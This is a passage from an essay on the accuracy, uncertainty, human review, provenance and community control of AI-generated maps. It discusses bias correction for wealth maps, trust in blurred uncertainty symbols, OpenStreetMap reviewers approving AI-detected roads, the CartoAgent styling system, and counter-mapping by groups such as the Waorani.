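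To tell whether these remedies have worked, auditors have to measure errors separately for each place. If a map's recall in a settlement is about 60%, an auditor needs roughly 370 randomly chosen real buildings there to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. With only 50 buildings, the margin is about 14 points. The same precision in each of 25 districts could require more than 9,000 buildings, which helps explain why publishers prefer to report one national figure.

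### Correcting wealth maps afterwards

Distortion is sometimes easier to repair, because the errors on an estimated map follow a pattern. Pettersson and colleagues tested two ways of correcting the pull toward the average without retraining the model. The simpler one reverses the straight-line relation between true and predicted wealth:

*corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) / k*

With the earlier illustrative values of *k* = 0.8 and *m* = 6, a village shown at 14 goes back to 10 and a suburb shown at 54 goes back to 60. The researchers estimate *k* and *m* from surveyed places kept out of the model's training. The second method, Tweedie's correction, moves each prediction by an amount that depends on how common similar predictions are, so the adjustment can vary along the scale.

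Pettersson and colleagues then averaged wealth over administrative regions in 30 African countries. Before correction, the slope between true and predicted wealth was 0.83, and the typical error was 2.67 points on a 100-point scale. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions were not pulled toward the average. Tweedie's correction raised the slope to 0.90 and cut the error by about a tenth, to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 surveyed places, the slope reached 0.99.

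The correction matters most to people who use wealth maps to judge whether aid worked. If *k* is 0.8, a programme that raised the wealth of a group of villages by five points appears to have raised it by four. Pettersson and colleagues compared map-based estimates of the effects of World Bank and Chinese aid projects with estimates from surveys. Tweedie's correction reduced the average gap between the two from 0.69 to 0.57 points.

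The correction may do much less for an agency that is choosing whom to help. If the agency applies the simpler formula to a whole map, every score changes but the ranking stays the same, so the poorest 20% of districts are the same as before. The list changes only if the agency uses a fixed cut-off, such as a score of 20, or corrects different areas separately. Dividing by 0.8 also makes the random errors a quarter larger, which is tolerable in an average over many villages but could badly mislead someone looking at a single village.

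A method that uses new survey data can do even better if there is enough data. But these surveys cost millions of dollars, and Pettersson and colleagues think more Demographic and Health Surveys are unlikely after cuts to the American aid agency that coordinated them. The researchers also warn users not to treat corrected estimates as fully unbiased.

### Drawing the doubt on the map

Even a corrected estimate can look more certain than it is. Many cartographers have recommended showing the uncertainty, and some hoped that doing so would make readers trust a map more. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on trust with 161 American adults in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*.

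One group of 82 people saw six maps of the United States with a crisp circle on each state. The maps showed figures for cohabiting couples, construction jobs, binge drinking, animal cruelty, carbon emissions and occupied housing. The other 79 people saw maps of the same figures, but the blur of each circle showed how uncertain that state's figure was. A legend explained that the most uncertain estimates came from smaller or more variable samples. After each map, participants rated it on the 12 adjectives of the MAPTRUST scale.

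People trusted the blurred maps less than the crisp ones. The odds of a higher rating were 0.372 times as great, so if half of the group that saw crisp maps gave a map at least 5 out of 7, roughly 27% of the group that saw blurred maps would have done so. Trust also fell as the blur increased. The odds of a higher rating were about half as great when most states had moderate uncertainty as when most had low uncertainty, and about a third as great when most had high uncertainty.

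Trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in crisp ones, and Srivastava and colleagues call these maps "trust-neutral". That label is a little generous, because their best estimate was still a drop of more than a third in the odds of trust, which a larger study might confirm. They found no support for the hope that showing a little uncertainty would raise trust.

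ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) presents the result as troubling, but it is also roughly what the blur is supposed to achieve. Readers relied less on a map based mostly on small samples than on one based on large samples, which is appropriate. Ratings for "accurate", "correct" and "error-free" fell the most, while "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly, so readers doubted the figures without concluding that the mapmaker was dishonest.

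The experiment can't show whether trust fell by the right amount. Srivastava and colleagues invented the levels of uncertainty and assigned them to states at random, so there was no real accuracy to compare trust with. Participants also rated each map as a whole, so their ratings can't show whether they trusted the crisp circles more than the blurred ones. An aid official ought to rely on the crisp circles and check the blurred ones, rather than trust the whole map less.

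Ratings also don't show what people would do with a map. Srivastava and colleagues cite an earlier weather experiment in which people took better precautions when the forecast gave a range instead of a single figure, and their trust did not fall. That is a better result than high or low trust alone. Researchers could run a similar test with poverty maps by asking officials to divide a budget.

Mapmakers, though, have little incentive to show uncertainty. Srivastava told ASU News that "there's no reward for including it". If two companies offer a ministry equally accurate poverty maps and only one map shows how uncertain its estimates are, the ministry may well buy the other. Disclosure helps readers but puts the mapmaker at a disadvantage and, on this evidence, doesn't even earn the mapmaker a reputation for honesty. A ministry or funder could remove the disadvantage by requiring every bidder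 to show uncertainty in the same way.

Error ranges also have to be accurate for everyone on the map, and ranges based only on urban or only on rural places may be wrong for people elsewhere. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* offers a method that keeps the ranges reliable even for the group where they would do worst, without making them needlessly wide. Ranges and blurred symbols cannot warn of a village that is missing from the map, because it has no symbol to blur, so mapmakers also have to mark the areas that nobody has checked.

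### When review becomes approval

Companies that add machine-made data to OpenStreetMap often point out that a person approves every feature. HeiGIT, the Heidelberg research institute, designed its experiment in Ghana to find out what these reviewers do, and whether they sometimes approve the model's suggestions just because they trust it.

The 37 participants belonged to student mapping groups, 24 at the University of Ghana and 13 at the University of Cape Coast. They checked roads that Meta's model had detected in parts of the country they knew, and could change anything they thought was wrong or accept a road as it was. Some had an area to themselves, while others were not told that they shared one. The researchers can therefore compare each road before and after editing, and see whether different people make the same corrections. Participants also reported how much they trusted the AI's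 roads and how confident they were in their own results.

HeiGIT's *Mapathon on AI-assisted mapping* (2026) announced the second of the two mapping events for 14 March. HeiGIT (2026) described the experiment later that month, setting out its questions but giving no results. Even in full results, agreement among mappers about a road would not prove them right, since they may all have made the same mistake. Researchers could check by visiting some of the roads, or by adding known false roads to the model's suggestions and counting how many the mappers accept.

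An earlier experiment by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team tested AI help with mapping buildings. According to a summary by bo_hot (2021) on OpenStreetMap's website, the help made beginners much faster without significantly changing the quality of their work. Experienced mappers slowed down at first and then became more efficient, also without losing quality. They were less tempted to accept a poor suggestion to save time.

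Mapping faster at the same error rate still produces more mistakes per hour. Suppose a group of beginners draws 1,000 buildings an hour, 100 of them badly, and the more experienced volunteers who check their work can just keep up. If AI triples the beginners' speed, they draw 300 bad buildings an hour, and 2,000 buildings an hour go unchecked. The summary warns of this "validation bottleneck" and therefore recommends teaching beginners about data quality when they start using the tool, which is easier than finding more reviewers.

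When there is too much to review, even careful reviewers can end up approving the AI's detections without properly checking them. In Ghana, each mapper's area covered about 7,885 square kilometres, which would take 22 hours just to look at, at ten seconds per square kilometre. The software can also discourage reviewers from rejecting errors. Someone who commented on the 2021 summary found false detections hard to report and had begun to feel obliged to map whatever the AI had identified. If reviewers can accept a road with one click but have to write an explanation to reject it, many will accept the doubtful ones.

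A project can test whether its reviewers catch false roads by comparing their rejection rate with the model's error rate. If an independent check shows that 20% of the model's suggested roads are false, a reviewer who sees 1,000 suggestions should reject about 200. A reviewer who rejects only 20 has let through about 180 false roads, or more if some rejections were wrong. Saying that a person checked the map then gives it more authority, although the review has made it very little more accurate.

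Review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, usually local knowledge, but reviewers may not have it. Heidelberg University reports that three-quarters of the AI-generated buildings in OpenStreetMap are in the United States, Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya, and that a fairly small group of mappers probably added most of them. The amount of AI-assisted mapping in a country was unrelated to the size of its mapping community. AI-generated buildings can therefore accumulate in places with few local volunteers to notice errors.

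### Letting AI change only the style

Invented geography has a more complete remedy. A mapmaker can keep the coordinates in a separate file and let the AI decide only how to draw them. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *CartoAgent*, built a system of this kind from five AI agents. The user supplies a picture to imitate and some map data, and the agents divide the work:

1. One agent describes the picture and lists its colours.
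2. A second writes a stylesheet, a text file that specifies the colour and thickness of each kind of road, park or river.
3. A third draws the icons.
4. A fourth puts the stylesheet and icons into a file that mapping software can read.
5. A fifth looks at the finished map and sends corrections back to the second.

When the picture was Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, for example, the reviewing agent's feedback was to make the main roads a softer brown-red and the water paler. Maps went through about 13 rounds of design and review on average. The researchers cleared the agent's memory before each round so that its reviews wouldn't become more lenient.

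Wang and colleagues tested the reviewing agent's design judgments by showing 17 cartography and GIS experts and students a picture and four maps based on it. One map was the version the agent had finally accepted, and the others were earlier drafts. Participants chose the accepted version 84% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This shows that people with some training largely agree with the agent's design judgments. The test did not measure whether the maps were accurate, since all four used the same data.

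The protection against invented features does not extend to anything an image model draws. The agent that draws icons used DALL·E, which produced one labelled "Cultural Landscpe". A stylesheet can also hide things that are in the data. Some early drafts gave the water and the background the same colour, which made them indistinguishable. The reviewing agent caught this, but it would miss subtler choices, such as making the lanes of a poor district so faint that they almost disappear. Gomboust's accurately surveyed map of Paris similarly played down ordinary houses.

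The method takes little extra work, though the researchers had to add the scale bar and north arrow themselves, and the user needs real map data to start with. Other systems can change more than the style. For example, *Agentic Hazard Mapper* describes MapGPT, an agent that can change individual parts of the map. But any house missing from the original data will also be missing from the restyled map, and because people tend to trust attractive maps more, the new style may make them less likely to suspect the omission.

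### Labels, records and plausibility checks

A reader who suspects an omission needs to know where the map's data came from. A provenance record can show which satellite image a house was mapped from, when the image was taken, which version of the model detected the house, the model's confidence score, and who approved the result. An agency that discovers a fault in one version of the model can then use the records to find every house that version added.

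Tags are less useful for identifying AI-generated roads than AI-generated buildings. Heidelberg University's researchers left roads out of their study of OpenStreetMap because they could not reliably identify the AI-generated ones, and a speaker at State of the Map Europe (2025) warned that AI-assisted mapping has no consistent system of tags. In its summary of the study by Andorful and colleagues, HeiGIT adds that smaller laboratories, as well as large companies, now generate such data and may import it without declaring its origin. HeiGIT also warns of an "accountability sink", an arrangement in which nobody in particular is answerable.

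A tag takes seconds to add, but it mostly helps someone else, who may need to find a bad batch of roads years later. Editing software could solve this by adding the tag automatically and keeping it when a mapper moves part of the road.

In Thummerer's survey, disclosing sources raised trust, and a detector like the one Kang and colleagues trained can flag some generated maps that have no label. But neither a label nor a detector shows whether a map is correct.

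In *How to trust AI-generated maps*, Gartner proposes plausibility checks. A reader or an expert would ask whether the training data were recent and varied, whether neighbouring areas fit together, and whether the map agrees with official sources. Rivers that flow uphill or cities in uninhabitable places would be warning signs. Gartner also recommends independent reviews, tests with unusual landscapes, and teaching readers to do basic checks themselves.

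Software could easily do some of this. For example, it could find rivers that flow uphill by comparing each river with an elevation map. Such checks should catch many invented features, but Gartner's paper is a proposal and doesn't test how many.

Checking a new map against official sources could make omissions worse. A real settlement missing from an official list, such as Lahore's register, would look like a mistake on the map, and a reviewer following the rule might delete it without sending anyone to look.

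*Conceptualizing and Validating the Trustworthiness of Maps* (2024), from Gartner's research group in Vienna, discusses two further proposals. "Going deep" would let a reader click on any part of a map to see the decisions behind it. "Going broad" would offer other maps of the same subject for comparison, much as Monmonier wanted in the early 1990s. The paper's experiment tested whether people's cultural background affected how they read Austrian and Kazakh map styles, not whether either proposal works. Nobody yet knows how many readers would click. A relief driver with only an hour to spare probably wouldn't, but a journalist or a lawyer for the residents might, and could then warn others about any problems they found.

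### Maps that residents control

All of these remedies leave the same people in charge of the map. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein object to this kind of repair and ask who does the work of data science, whose goals it serves and who benefits. They argue that concepts such as "fairness" and "transparency" can leave existing power in place because they treat injustice as a fault in a technical system. They prefer to start from justice and the history that produced the inequality. From this point of view, raising a settlement's recall from 60% to 95% still leaves open whether the residents wanted to be mapped and who will get the file.

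D'Ignazio and Klein give the example of a 1971 map of the places in Detroit where commuters' cars had killed Black children. A group led by Gwendolyn Warren, a young Black organiser, and the geographer William Bunge made the map. The group needed political contacts to get the records from the police. D'Ignazio and Klein compare the map with one from 1939 that marked Detroit's Black districts as bad risks for loans. Both maps use ordinary cartographic techniques, but they differ in who made them and what they were for, which a test of accuracy would not reveal.

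Nancy Peluso named this kind of work *counter-mapping* in 1995, when she wrote about villagers in Indonesian Borneo who mapped their forests to contest the government's maps. She also warned that drawing fixed lines can make flexible customary boundaries rigid. A related movement, public participation GIS, developed in American universities at about the same time. It aimed to give residents a part in official planning, so it usually depended on officials who were willing to listen.

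The Waorani of Ecuador had more control over the mapping than most communities. Villagers in Pastaza province mapped their own land, including hunting trails, fishing places and medicinal plants. Outside organisations gave technical help, and one of them, Digital Democracy, developed Mapeo, a mapping app that works offline and lets communities keep their own data. The government's map showed the same forest as an oil block. In April 2019 a court ruled that the state had not properly consulted the Waorani before planning to offer the land to oil companies. The ruling stopped the auction of about half a million acres.

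The ruling was about consultation, so it can't be credited entirely to the map. But their map helped the Waorani show how they used land that the official map presented as an oil field. They also decided what to leave out and who could see it, choices that no building detector gives the people being mapped. Making the map took a great deal of time on foot, and the method would be far too slow for a continent.

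Participatory GeoAI is meant to combine that kind of local control with the speed of a model. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team is developing fAIr, a platform where local mappers can train a model with their own labels. Heidelberg University recommends it as a community-driven approach, though everyone who collaborated on its study has also contributed to the platform. The stated purpose is to make humanitarian mapping more efficient and accurate, but a project could achieve both without giving residents any say in whether their homes are mapped. Residents would also lose control of the result once it was in OpenStreetMap, where anyone, including a demolition department, can download it.

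Critics have long worried that participation can be an empty formality. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and called it tokenism if nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. A company that shows residents a finished map and asks for comments is consulting them at best.

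Participation can also be unpaid labour, as Mona Sloane and colleagues argued of machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). If 40 residents spend two eight-hour days labelling roofs, they give the project 640 hours of work. The company keeps the improved model, while the residents may receive only lunch and a certificate. One of the principles in *Data Feminism* is to make such labour visible, which would mean at least crediting it. Paying residents is fairer, but paying by the image, as in the riverside settlement, rewards speed over care.

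One test of whether residents have real control over a map, rather than just formal control, is whether they could have stopped it. The Waorani could have kept their map to themselves, but people near the 67 patches of forest in OpenAI's Amazon contest had no such choice. Residents who use fAIr have partial control, since they can decline to train a model of their own settlement but can't prevent Google or Microsoft from mapping it.
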